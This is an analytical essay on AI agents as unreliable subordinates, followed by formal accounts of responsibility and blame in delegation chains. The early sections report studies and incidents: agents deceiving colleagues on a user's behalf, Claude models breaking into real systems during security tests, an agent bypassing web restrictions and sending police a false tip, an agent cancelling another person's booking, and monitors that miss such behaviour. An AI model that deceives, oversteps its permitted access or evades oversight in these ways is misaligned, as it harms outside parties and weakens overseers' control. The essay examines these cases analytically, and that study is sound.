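An inspector that writes "checked" without checking may be mistaken, reckless or strategic. Showing that it is strategic requires evidence that its conduct or reports depend on what others can see, or at least that it knowingly misled them. Much of the published evidence on AI agents was not collected to determine whether they act strategically.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examined 424 records of AI agents handling simulated customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies. They used a language model to extract rules from each agent's instructions and to check whether the agent had followed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of three older models in the study, completed 58 tasks with a perfect score for the outcome, but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83 per cent).

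Most of the violations were minor. Claude's most common violation was sending the customer a message and using a software tool in the same step, which its instructions prohibited. In one record, it broke a rule against subjective comments by telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". Other violations were more serious: Claude failed 30 times to confirm that a change had gone through, and OpenAI's o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times. A company that judged these agents only by results would have missed all of these violations, just as the food company would miss a skipped check on a load that arrived in good condition.

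Despite its title, the study contains no evidence of wilful non-compliance. Sharma and colleagues did not vary how much of their behaviour the agents thought anyone could see, and they acknowledge that an agent that does a sum without the required calculator may be treating the rule as unnecessary. The 83 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often AI agents are insincere. Error, or a habit of taking shortcuts, explains the records at least as well as insincerity does.

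*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gives much stronger evidence of deception. It simulates a company in which four employees let AI agents divide up their work through a messaging service. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, had each told colleagues in confidence that they would not work with a third, Bob, because of repeated harassment, but one of them had to. The agents had this information from private messages, and the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for reasons. Nobody had told the agents to deceive, but an agent could not be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the task without Bob all at once.

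The main experiment used seven models with publicly available parameters. Of 140 agents, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those deceived the others. Of the 107, 41 made false claims, for example about how well prepared Alice was for the other task, and 66 gave a true consideration as though it were the real reason. The other 28 of the 135 did not deceive, mostly because they declined to explain themselves. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks staffed.

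Half of the agents that made false claims had noted in their written reasoning that the claim was false, and nearly all of these then gave reasons to dismiss the doubt. In a version with strict confidentiality rules, adding an instruction never to lie did not reduce false claims, which 30 agents in 100 made with the instruction and 28 without it. Instructions about secrecy had a much larger effect. Without one, 71 per cent of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, compared with 29 per cent under a moderate instruction and 1 per cent under a strong one. But the share of agents that avoided deception also fell, from 38 per cent with no secrecy instruction to about 20 per cent with either secrecy instruction.

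The two commercial models in the main experiment told fewer outright falsehoods. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 4 of 20 cases, though it misdirected in 11. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases. But when Taraz and colleagues gave it a convenient excuse, a movable appointment it could present as fixed, it used the excuse in 8 of 10 runs.

This is strategic concealment on the principal's behalf. The agents misled colleagues to get their own employee what she wanted, although some also promised favours she had never approved. Loyalty to one party in a chain of delegation therefore does not guarantee honesty towards the rest. An orchestrator that faithfully served the warehouse manager, for example, might hide the manager's mistakes from the head office.

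Taraz and colleagues do not present their figures as general rates of deception. They tested only one scenario, designed to block the honest ways out, and some models showed signs of recognising that they were being tested.

Laboratory case studies that Anthropic published in 2026 come closer to the dishonest inspector. AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act on their behalf. In some cases, a model acted against the user's instructions from a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. Anthropic presents the cases as examples that developers can use to measure similar failures, and they are not evidence of how often an agent would do such things at work.

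### Unintended actions in real systems

On September 9, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was instructed to attack a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, which made them an incomplete contract in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms.

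The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It has since concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

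Several experiments led to that change. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only 1 per cent. The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45 per cent of runs either way. When a message stated that the system was real, the model abandoned the original plan every time, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

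Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, because it continued when others might get hurt. Recent activity also strongly influenced the model. A reminder about which systems were in bounds stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier.

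The other three cases were different. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because its name was similar to the fictional target's. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. In most reruns, though, it carried on, so it may have stopped by luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of that case.

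Anthropic found no attempt in any of the four to hide evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. When researchers paused Mythos 5 and asked whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. Anthropic regards the effect as small, but it slightly complicates the finding, because one would expect a strategic subordinate to change its report depending on who will read it.

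A similar incident at OpenAI also looks like reckless pursuit of a task. DeBardeleben recounts that in July 2026, an AI agent in an internal test got out of its test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days while looking for solutions to the test. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue" because, on the available evidence, it never stopped pursuing the objective it was given.

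All of these models were instructed to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), is more relevant to everyday work. It describes how Claude ran commands on a server it should not have accessed, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world effects and judged these cases much less severe than the break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations.

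In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, falsely claiming that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" (quoted in IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The claim could have misled an investigation. But a false statement to an outsider is different from a false report to one's principal, and nothing in the published account suggests that the model was covering anything up.

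Taraz and colleagues describe a case from ordinary use in August 2026. A man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. Without being asked to, the agent cancelled another member's reservation, and it couldn't undo the cancellation. As in most of the incidents with real consequences, the agent was overzealous, whereas the standard subordinate in the economic model does too little.

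| Case | Setting | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Broken procedures in customer service | simulated work | error or habitual shortcuts; intent unknown |
| False reasons for avoiding Bob | simulated work | strategic concealment from colleagues, on the user's behalf |
| Altered records and hidden code change | laboratory case studies | strategic concealment |
| Claude Mythos 5 | security test that reached real systems | reckless pursuit of the task |
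| Claude Opus 4.7 | security test that reached real systems | error about what was in bounds, then recklessness |
| Internal research model | security test that reached real systems | error, made worse by biased reasoning |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | security test that reached real systems | recklessness, on a preliminary assessment |
| OpenAI's agent at Hugging Face | security test that reached real systems | reckless pursuit of the task |
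| Claude on government and other websites | Anthropic's tests and internal use | mostly reckless pursuit of the task |
| Cancelled gym reservation | ordinary use | reckless pursuit of the task |

All the strategic cases in this table come from simulations. Researchers are more likely to find deception there because they can build a situation in which deception benefits the agent and read everything the agent writes. In ordinary use, recklessness is easier to notice than concealment, because a stranger whose reservation disappears will complain, while a false log entry that causes no trouble may go unnoticed. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training for similar break-ins and found none of comparable severity beyond the four, but it looked for signs of internet access, not false reports.

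The finding that the models in the four break-ins concealed nothing also comes from Anthropic, which built them. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When it tested its newer monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

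METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four break-ins independently. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff for eight weeks, or longer if both sides agree. Anthropic has far better means of checking than any of its customers, but still had to revise its first account within six weeks.

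## Who is responsible when a subordinate may disobey

A company that rents an autonomous agent to inspect food has to give it orders without being sure that it will follow them. This uncertainty affects what the company should pay, what it should audit, and who is responsible if the food spoils.

### The power to prevent harm

Much of the formal work on responsibility starts from the principle, discussed by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in 1969, that a person is morally responsible for an action "only if he could have done otherwise". Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, apply this principle by defining an agent as counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some point before it happened, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did.

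The definition can be applied using a decision tree in which each branching point belongs to the agent that moves there. The procedure marks every harmless outcome, then works backwards. It marks a point where the agent in question moves if at least one option leads to a marked point. It marks a point where someone else moves only if all the options do. The marked points are those from which the agent can guarantee that no harm occurs. If the path to a harmful outcome passed through one of them, the agent is responsible for that outcome.

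Nobody has to guess at motives, which helps when some of the agents are machines. But people have to agree on the tree, including which options each agent had, and the verdict can depend heavily on that.

### The shipment game

Suppose that food spoils exactly when nobody checks it. The company directly orders the inspector to "check" or "skip", and the inspector hears the order and can then do either. The company orders "skip" to save time, the inspector skips, and the food spoils.

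If the inspector is certain to comply, the company makes the only decision in the tree. Ordering "check" would have guaranteed sound food, so the company is responsible. The inspector is not responsible, having had no choice to make.

If the inspector might disobey, the tree has a second level. The inspector could ignore an order to check, so no order guarantees anything, and the company is not responsible. The inspector is responsible instead, because it could have checked despite the order. As before, the company gave a bad order and the inspector carried it out. But the possibility that the inspector would have ignored a good order shifts all the responsibility to the inspector, even if the chance of that was one in a million.

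Naumov and Tao's example has the same feature. To launch certain American nuclear missiles, the President must authorise the launch and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. If an enemy attacks and the President never orders retaliation, the President is not counterfactually responsible for the lack of a response, because the officers might not have turned their keys. They add that the President is responsible in another sense, for "seeing to it" that no strike took place. In this sense, an agent is responsible if its act removed the last chance of a different outcome. The company isn't responsible for its "skip" order in this sense either, because the inspector could still have checked afterwards.

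Now suppose the company can also cancel the shipment and keep the food in cold storage. It can once again guarantee that nothing spoils, so it is responsible whenever it ships the food and the food spoils, even if it ordered a check and had every reason to expect that the check would be done.

| What happened | Inspector certain to obey | Inspector may disobey | Inspector may disobey, company can cancel |
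|---|---|---|---|
| Company orders "skip", inspector skips | company responsible | inspector responsible | both responsible |
| Company orders "check", inspector skips | cannot occur | inspector responsible | both responsible |

The entry "cannot occur" is a serious problem for any investigator who assumes sincere compliance. That assumption rules out the case where the company orders a check and the inspector ignores it, so the investigator would take spoiled food as proof that the company ordered "skip". If the inspector had in fact ignored an order to check, the investigator would hold the company responsible for an order it never gave.

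The verdict in the last column seems too harsh on a company that ordered the check. Counterfactual responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm, not on who did anything wrong. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a similar real case, in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. Under this definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have prevented it by driving on. The lorry driver is not, because the lorry was too heavy to stop in time.

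### Holding the subordinate's conduct fixed

Under a rival definition in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024), an agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented that outcome while everyone else kept to their actual strategies. The superior's responsibility therefore depends on what would have happened if the superior alone had acted differently. The inspector's strategy here is a complete plan covering what it would do after either order.

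Suppose again that the company cannot cancel, orders "skip", and the inspector skips the check. The company is responsible if the inspector would have obeyed an order to check, but not if the inspector would have skipped anyway. This is closer to ordinary judgement than excusing the company because of a remote possibility. But two companies that give the same careless order can now receive different verdicts because of a fact about their inspectors that neither company knew.

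The definition also gives a strange result when the inspector always does the opposite of what it is told. If the company orders "check" and the inspector skips, the company is passively responsible, because ordering "skip" would have saved the food. Parker and colleagues deal with such cases by allowing excuses. An agent is liable only if the better alternative was at least as good as its actual choice against every strategy the others might have had. Ordering "skip" would have been worse with an obedient inspector, so the company has an excuse for ordering "check".

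Excuses also solve the problem with cancelling, provided that the company values delivering food as well as not spoiling it. The company is not liable merely because it shipped, since cancelling would have been worse than ordering a check if the inspector had obeyed. However, the range of possible inspector strategies has to be realistic. If it includes contrary inspectors, who do the opposite of what they are told, the company can excuse even its "skip" order because a contrary inspector would have responded with a check. That excuse fails if every inspector either obeys, always checks or always skips.

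Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their definition requires full knowledge of everyone's strategies, which is hard to obtain, especially about people. After a "skip" order, nobody has seen what the inspector would have done if given the opposite order. The provider of an AI agent could rerun it from the same point with the order changed. The agent would probably check in some proportion of runs, which suits an account that allows for degrees.

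### Degrees of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with how much an act raised the probability of harm compared with an alternative. They then reduce the result if the alternative would have been more costly:

blame = (probability of harm with the act − probability with the alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

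If the alternative would have made harm more likely, the blame is zero. If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest blame counts. *N* is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less an agent can use cost as an excuse.

Suppose the inspector obeys an order to check 80% of the time and always skips when told to. Ordering "skip" makes spoilage certain, while ordering "check" would have reduced the probability of spoilage to 0.2. If the two orders cost the same, the company's blame for ordering "skip" is 0.8. If the inspector instead disobeys an order to check only one time in a million, the blame is almost 1, so a remote possibility of disobedience no longer excuses the company.

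If the company orders a check and the inspector ignores it, the company's only better alternative was to cancel, which would have reduced the probability of spoilage from 0.2 to zero. If cancelling costs 900 and *N* is 1000, the company's blame is 0.2 × (1000 − 900)/1000 = 0.02. If *N* is 10,000, its blame is about 0.18, nine times as high. *N* sets how much the cost counts, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit is partly subjective.

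If blame depends on what the company itself believed, a company that thought its inspector never obeyed would bear almost no blame for ordering "skip". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that blame should sometimes depend on the probabilities the agent should have had. A doctor who didn't read the warnings about a drug cannot defend the prescription by saying they sincerely believed it was safe. The same applies to a company that guessed its inspector would disobey without ever looking at the inspector's record.

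Individual blame can also add up to too little. If a fisherman justifiably expects everyone else to overfish, limiting his own catch would hardly improve the chances of saving the stock, so he bears little blame when it collapses, and the same is true of each of the others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest assessing the fishermen as a single agent and then dividing the blame among them, perhaps by a method from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*.

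That method counts how many other things would have had to change before one agent's act decided the outcome. If the number is *k*, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In an election won 11–0, five other votes would have had to change before any one voter could alter the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. If three inspectors must each check one part of a food container and all three skip their checks, the other two would have had to check before any one inspector's check could save the food, so each has a degree of 1/3.

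*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. A modified version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than a simple counterfactual test did.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have given what it knows. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

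The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result in game theory, is another method for assigning responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies it to two vehicles that approach an icy junction without braking and crash. Had they braked, one would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.6. The vehicle with the better chance of stopping receives 0.64 of the responsibility and the other 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the probability that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

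The same method can divide responsibility when the inspector obeys a "skip" order. It uses the probability of spoilage if some of the agents acted as they did and the rest did their best to prevent it. If both acted as they did, spoilage is certain. If only the company's conduct stays the same, the probability is 0, because the inspector could check despite the order. If only the inspector's conduct stays the same, the probability is 0.2, because the company could order a check, but the inspector ignores such an order one time in five. The company's share is the average of what its conduct adds to the probability on its own (0) and what it adds to the inspector's (0.8), so the company receives 0.4 and the inspector 0.6.

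The obedient inspector still receives the larger share of responsibility because it, unlike the company, could have guaranteed sound food. Mu and Najib do not claim to measure moral responsibility, and a person deciding whom to blame might well reverse the shares.

### When nobody could have prevented the harm

A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no party is responsible. Jiang and Naumov's main example is clemency. In many American states, a death row prisoner can be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. Suppose both refuse and evidence later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have saved the prisoner alone, so neither is counterfactually responsible.

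Deciding in sequence can close some responsibility gaps, because whoever decides later knows more. If two drivers will collide unless one slows down and the other doesn't, neither can guarantee safety if they act at the same time. Once one has acted, the other can avoid the collision and is responsible for failing to. This does not work for clemency. If the board decides first and refuses, it could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, and the governor can no longer save the prisoner. If the governor decides first and refuses, the same is true with the roles reversed.

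The three-tier shipment chain has the same structure if the inspector checks only when an order reaches it. If the orchestrator doesn't pass on the company's order, nobody checks and the food spoils. The orchestrator could not have guaranteed a check, because the inspector might have skipped it, and the inspector never had the chance to check. So neither of them is responsible, and without the power to cancel, the company isn't responsible either.

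*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) shows that when two agents act in turn, somebody is always responsible if seeing to an outcome also counts as responsibility. In Shi's definition, an agent sees to an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, never lost that power, and removed the last alternative. When the board refuses clemency, it sees to it that the prisoner isn't released.

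A responsibility gap can return when there are three agents. Barry Beach was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana when doubts grew about his conviction. The board was set to refuse clemency, while the governor supported it. In December 2014, legislators introduced a bill that would let the governor grant clemency without the board's approval. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused clemency, nobody would have been responsible under either definition for Beach staying in prison. The board could not have ensured at the outset that he stayed there, because the legislature could have let the governor overrule it. In fact, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill, and the governor granted clemency in November 2015.

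For cases like this, Shi asks who is responsible for the gap itself. The legislature could have passed the bill and ensured that someone would be responsible, so rejecting it would have made the legislature second-order responsible for the gap. Shi suggests that a gap in an organisation often means that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way.

If the orchestrator withholds an order to check, it is second-order responsible for the spoiled food, because passing the order on would have made the inspector responsible for any spoilage. If the company instead orders "skip" at the top of the chain, nobody below can save the food or make anyone else responsible for it, so the company is third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a fixed order and knowing all earlier actions, then someone is responsible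 at some order no higher than *n*.

The theorem guarantees that the search will find a responsible party, but it doesn't determine how much blame that party deserves. A company that caused the problem by giving a bad order has the most indirect kind of responsibility. The definition gives no reason to treat this as either less serious than the inspector's responsibility for a skipped check or equally serious.

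The main alternative is to hold groups responsible. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) imagine four leaders who each drop a pill into a king's wine. Two pills contain poison and two contain an antidote that is fatal in excess. No leader could have saved the king alone, but the last two to act could have saved him together if one had dropped his pill and the other had not. Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold a group responsible if it had such a joint strategy, knew enough to carry it out, and contained no unnecessary members. They use the Shapley value to divide the responsibility among individuals.

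If the orchestrator in the shipment chain withholds the order, the smallest group that could have saved the food is the orchestrator and the inspector. Under group responsibility, the inspector would then share responsibility, which is awkward because it never received an order. Second-order responsibility, by contrast, falls on the orchestrator alone.

A company can avoid this gap by giving the inspector its orders directly, or by giving it standing permission to check without an order. The inspector can then always guarantee sound food, so it is responsible for every spoiled shipment, even when the company told it to skip the check. In a short chain, anyone can look for gaps by going through the tree. In larger systems, the number of combinations grows exponentially, and Jiang and Naumov conclude from their complexity results that no efficient general procedure exists for finding gaps in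 compactly described systems.

### When several parties could have prevented it

Giving more agents the power to prevent harm closes responsibility gaps but creates diffusion of responsibility, in which several agents are responsible for one outcome. Each can blame the others for the harm or rely on them to prevent it. In the shipment game, diffusion appears as soon as the company can cancel.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that two agents who act in turn and know each other's moves can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of them is a "dictator", able to bring about any of the possible outcomes alone. If the company can't cancel the shipment, the inspector is a dictator, because it can save or spoil the food whatever the company orders. Once the company can cancel, the inspector can no longer make sure that the food spoils,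 and the company can't either, because the inspector might check. Neither is then a dictator, so there must be an outcome for which both are responsible. Here that outcome is the spoiled shipment, so a company that wants to keep its power to cancel has to accept a share of the responsibility for it.

Three or more agents can also avoid diffusion through what Naumov and Tao call an elected dictatorship, in which the agents' earlier moves determine which of them will make the final decision alone. For example, the company and the orchestrator could decide which of several inspectors has the last word on a container. Their companion paper on responsibility gaps shows that an elected dictatorship is also the only way to avoid gaps, at least when every agent knows what has happened so far. But these theorems cover good outcomes as well as bad ones, so some of the gaps are cases in which nobody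 deserves credit. A company that only wants someone to answer for spoiled food can choose from more arrangements.

Diffusion of responsibility may even be desirable. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat it as a safeguard against unreliable or rogue AI agents. In their example, six factories discharge waste into three lakes, and four discharges into one lake kill its fish. If a single AI agent controls all the factories, one error can kill the fish. If two agents control three factories each, either can protect every lake by spreading its own discharges evenly, whatever the other does, so both are responsible if any fish die.

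Mohsen and Naumov say that a system has *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. They prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, then some division among *k* agents does too, and they give an efficient method for finding it. For example, if a company can achieve two-oversight, it can do so with two decision-makers.

Adding a second inspector can therefore create either a safeguard or a gap in responsibility, depending on how the company combines the two checks. If one check is enough to protect the food, each inspector can guarantee safety, and both are responsible for a loss. If the food needs both checks and the inspectors act at the same time, neither can guarantee safety, and nobody is responsible when both skip their checks.

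However, the safeguard is only the power to prevent harm, and an agent might not use it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes that a machine could decline a request if it believes another agent can handle it and is more responsible for it. That would avoid duplicated work, but if two inspectors each considered the other more responsible, neither would do the inspection. Two copies of the same model could easily make the same misjudgement.

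When parties share a decision, one of them alone can be responsible for seeing to the outcome. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) models the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. In its simplified version, the human driver can brake or hand control to the autopilot, which can brake or hand it back. If neither brakes, both are counterfactually responsible, but only the human sees to the death, because the human makes the last move. That is a questionable basis for blame, because whoever acts last may also have the least time and information. A system that returns control just before a crash would leave its human driver in that position.

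### Knowledge and intention

An agent may have a strategy that would prevent harm without knowing which strategy it is. Naumov and Tao illustrate this with a tied election that a county council in England decided in 2017 by drawing straws. The loser could have won by pulling the other straw, but it would be absurd to hold him responsible for losing, because he could not tell the straws apart. They therefore hold an agent responsible only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. A company that has one reliable and one unreliable inspection program, and cannot tell which is which, is in the same position as the loser.

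This requirement can make ignorance an advantage. A company that could have tested both programs but chose not to seems more to blame than one that had no test available. What the company should have known also matters here, as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of the doctor.

A lazy inspector and a saboteur may both know that their actions could lead to spoiled food, but they differ in what they intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. An inspector that skips a check to save effort would skip it even if this could not affect the food, so it does not intend the spoilage. A saboteur that switches off the cooling does intend it, because it would have no reason to do so if the food were going to spoil anyway. Both are counterfactually responsible, but most people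 would judge the saboteur more harshly.

Intention also helps in judging the company's "skip" order. If the company gave the order to save time, it intended the inspector to skip the check but did not intend the loss. A definition based only on power leaves out this intention whenever the inspector might have disobeyed.

Power may not even be necessary for blame. Mohsen and Naumov note that Frankfurt himself constructed cases in which his principle gives the wrong result. Suppose, in a similar case, the warehouse inspector decides to skip a check to save effort. Unknown to the inspector, the orchestrator would have locked the container if the inspector had tried to check it. The inspector could not have saved the food, so it is not counterfactually responsible. But it behaved like any other shirking inspector, and the lock played no part in its decision.

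Given these objections, counterfactual responsibility is best treated as a test of who could have prevented harm. The test is useful for designing a chain of delegation, because a company can find out in advance which agents could prevent harm. Assigning blame also requires evidence about what each party knew and wanted.

### When the subordinate is a machine

If the inspector may disobey and the company cannot cancel, then the inspector alone is responsible. If that inspector is a program that cannot deserve blame, nobody is left to blame. Naumov and Tao distinguish this kind of responsibility gap, which exists because an agent lacks moral agency, from the kind caused by how a group divides its decisions. A shipment chain can divide its decisions without creating a gap and still have one because its last agent is a machine.

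*The Responsibility Gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can leave nobody fairly responsible for what they do. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict how a machine will act once it has learned from experience, so neither has enough control to be fairly blamed. *Killer Robots* (Robert Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not foresee the act, or the commanding officer, whose orders did not determine it, and pointless to blame the weapon, which cannot be punished. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

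*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view of the machine, arguing that an autonomous agent that receives an instruction decides what happens, just as the catcher, not the thrower, decides whether to catch a ball. On this view, responsibility lies with the recipient, and attempts to shift it back to the provider will end in conflict. This is close to the verdict in the shipment game without cancellation and shares its weakness of excusing a company that gave a bad order. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) objects that punishment does not mean the same thing for a machine, and concludes that moral and legal responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that build and use AI systems.

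Even if that is right, there may be several such people and organisations. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility for an AI agent's act should fall on its owner, the user whose request triggered it, or the organisation that deployed it. Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents trigger one another's behaviour.

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that someone can accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior officer could do this for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of using it. The food company could similarly name a manager who answers for every spoiled shipment. This ensures that someone answers, but it is less clear that volunteering makes a person deserve blame for an unforeseeable act.

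Shi's answer is higher-order responsibility, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody can be blamed directly. A designer or company bears it if they could have kept a person in a position to prevent the harm and didn't. When young children commit crimes, people ask whether their guardians are responsible, and Shi thinks the same applies to autonomous agents and their designers.

The option to cancel also weakens Matthias's argument. A company can keep a truck in the yard without predicting what its inspector will do. It controls whether to rely on the machine, even if it can't control what the machine then does. But a company that can cancel is counterfactually responsible for every loss, including those that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, so the question is whether it was reasonable to ship.

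*The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) takes a similar position and denies that responsibility gaps exist. On this view, either someone deserves indirect blame for building, selling or permitting a machine that was too risky, or nobody is to blame for the harm. If the company had tested its inspector thoroughly and had good reason to trust it, a skipped check might be nobody's fault. If the company had ignored a string of false log entries, it would be to blame for sending the truck out, whatever it had ordered the inspector to do.

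## Inferring who failed from outcomes and records

These verdicts all depend on knowing what the company ordered and what the inspector did. After a loss, an investigator usually has to infer both from the state of the food and the surviving records, some of which the suspects wrote.

### What a spoiled load reveals

As before, food spoils with probability 0.1 after a check and 0.4 without one. Suppose the company deals directly with its inspectors, and they check 80 per cent of loads. Out of 1,000 loads, they check 800, of which 80 spoil, and skip 200, of which 80 also spoil. When a load arrives spoiled, the probability that the inspector skipped the check is therefore 80/160 = 0.5.

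Spoilage is four times as likely after a skipped check, so finding a load spoiled quadruples the odds that its check was skipped, here from 1:4 to 1:1. The result depends just as much on how reliable the inspectors already were. If they check 95 per cent of loads, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of only 0.17. Six in ten unchecked loads still arrive in good condition, so a company that investigates only spoiled loads misses most of the skipped checks.

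Now add an orchestrator that relays the order 90 per cent of the time. The inspector never checks without the order, and makes 80 per cent of the checks it is told to make. A load can spoil in three ways:

- The orchestrator doesn't relay the order: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040
- The inspector receives the order and skips the check: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072
- Both do their jobs and the food spoils anyway: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072

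The total is 0.184. Dividing each figure by the total gives the probabilities after a spoiled load: about 0.22 that the orchestrator failed, 0.39 that the inspector failed, and 0.39 that nobody did.

So the probability that someone failed is about 0.61, but neither agent is more likely than not to have failed, which is the usual standard of proof in civil courts. If the company dismissed the inspector as the likelier culprit, it would be wrong six times in ten. A longer chain makes the culprit harder to identify. With a second orchestrator that also relays 90 per cent of its orders, the probability that someone failed rises to 0.68, but the probability that it was the inspector falls to 0.32.

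Even a proven failure may not have caused the loss. If a check never does harm, 10 of every 40 unchecked loads that spoil would have spoiled even with a check, so the missing check caused the loss in three quarters of these cases. For a given spoiled load, the probability that someone failed is 0.61, but the probability that the failure caused the spoilage is 0.61 × 0.75, or about 0.46, which is below one half.

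The company can learn more about an inspector from a long series of loads than from any single load. If the order always arrives, an inspector that never skips a check will lose about 10 loads in 100, and one that skips a fifth of its checks will lose about 16. Luck alone often moves such counts by three or four. Over 1,000 shipments the expected losses are 100 and 160, and luck would rarely produce a gap that large. The company could then be confident that an inspector skips checks, but it would not know which ones.

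### Penalising an agent known to be faultless

In the basic model, the bonus of 100 makes the inspector check every load, so the odds of a skipped check are zero, and they stay at zero when the company multiplies them by four after a spoiled load. If the company forgave spoiled loads for that reason, the inspector would collect 100 regardless and would stop checking. The penalty therefore falls on one load in ten, even though the inspector checked every load.

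The best contract in Holmström's 1979 model resembles a judgment of the agent's conduct. Its bonuses and penalties are proportional to how strongly the outcome would suggest that the agent had not done what was expected. Holmström concedes in a footnote that this interpretation is not quite accurate, but thinks it matches how people reason in practice well.

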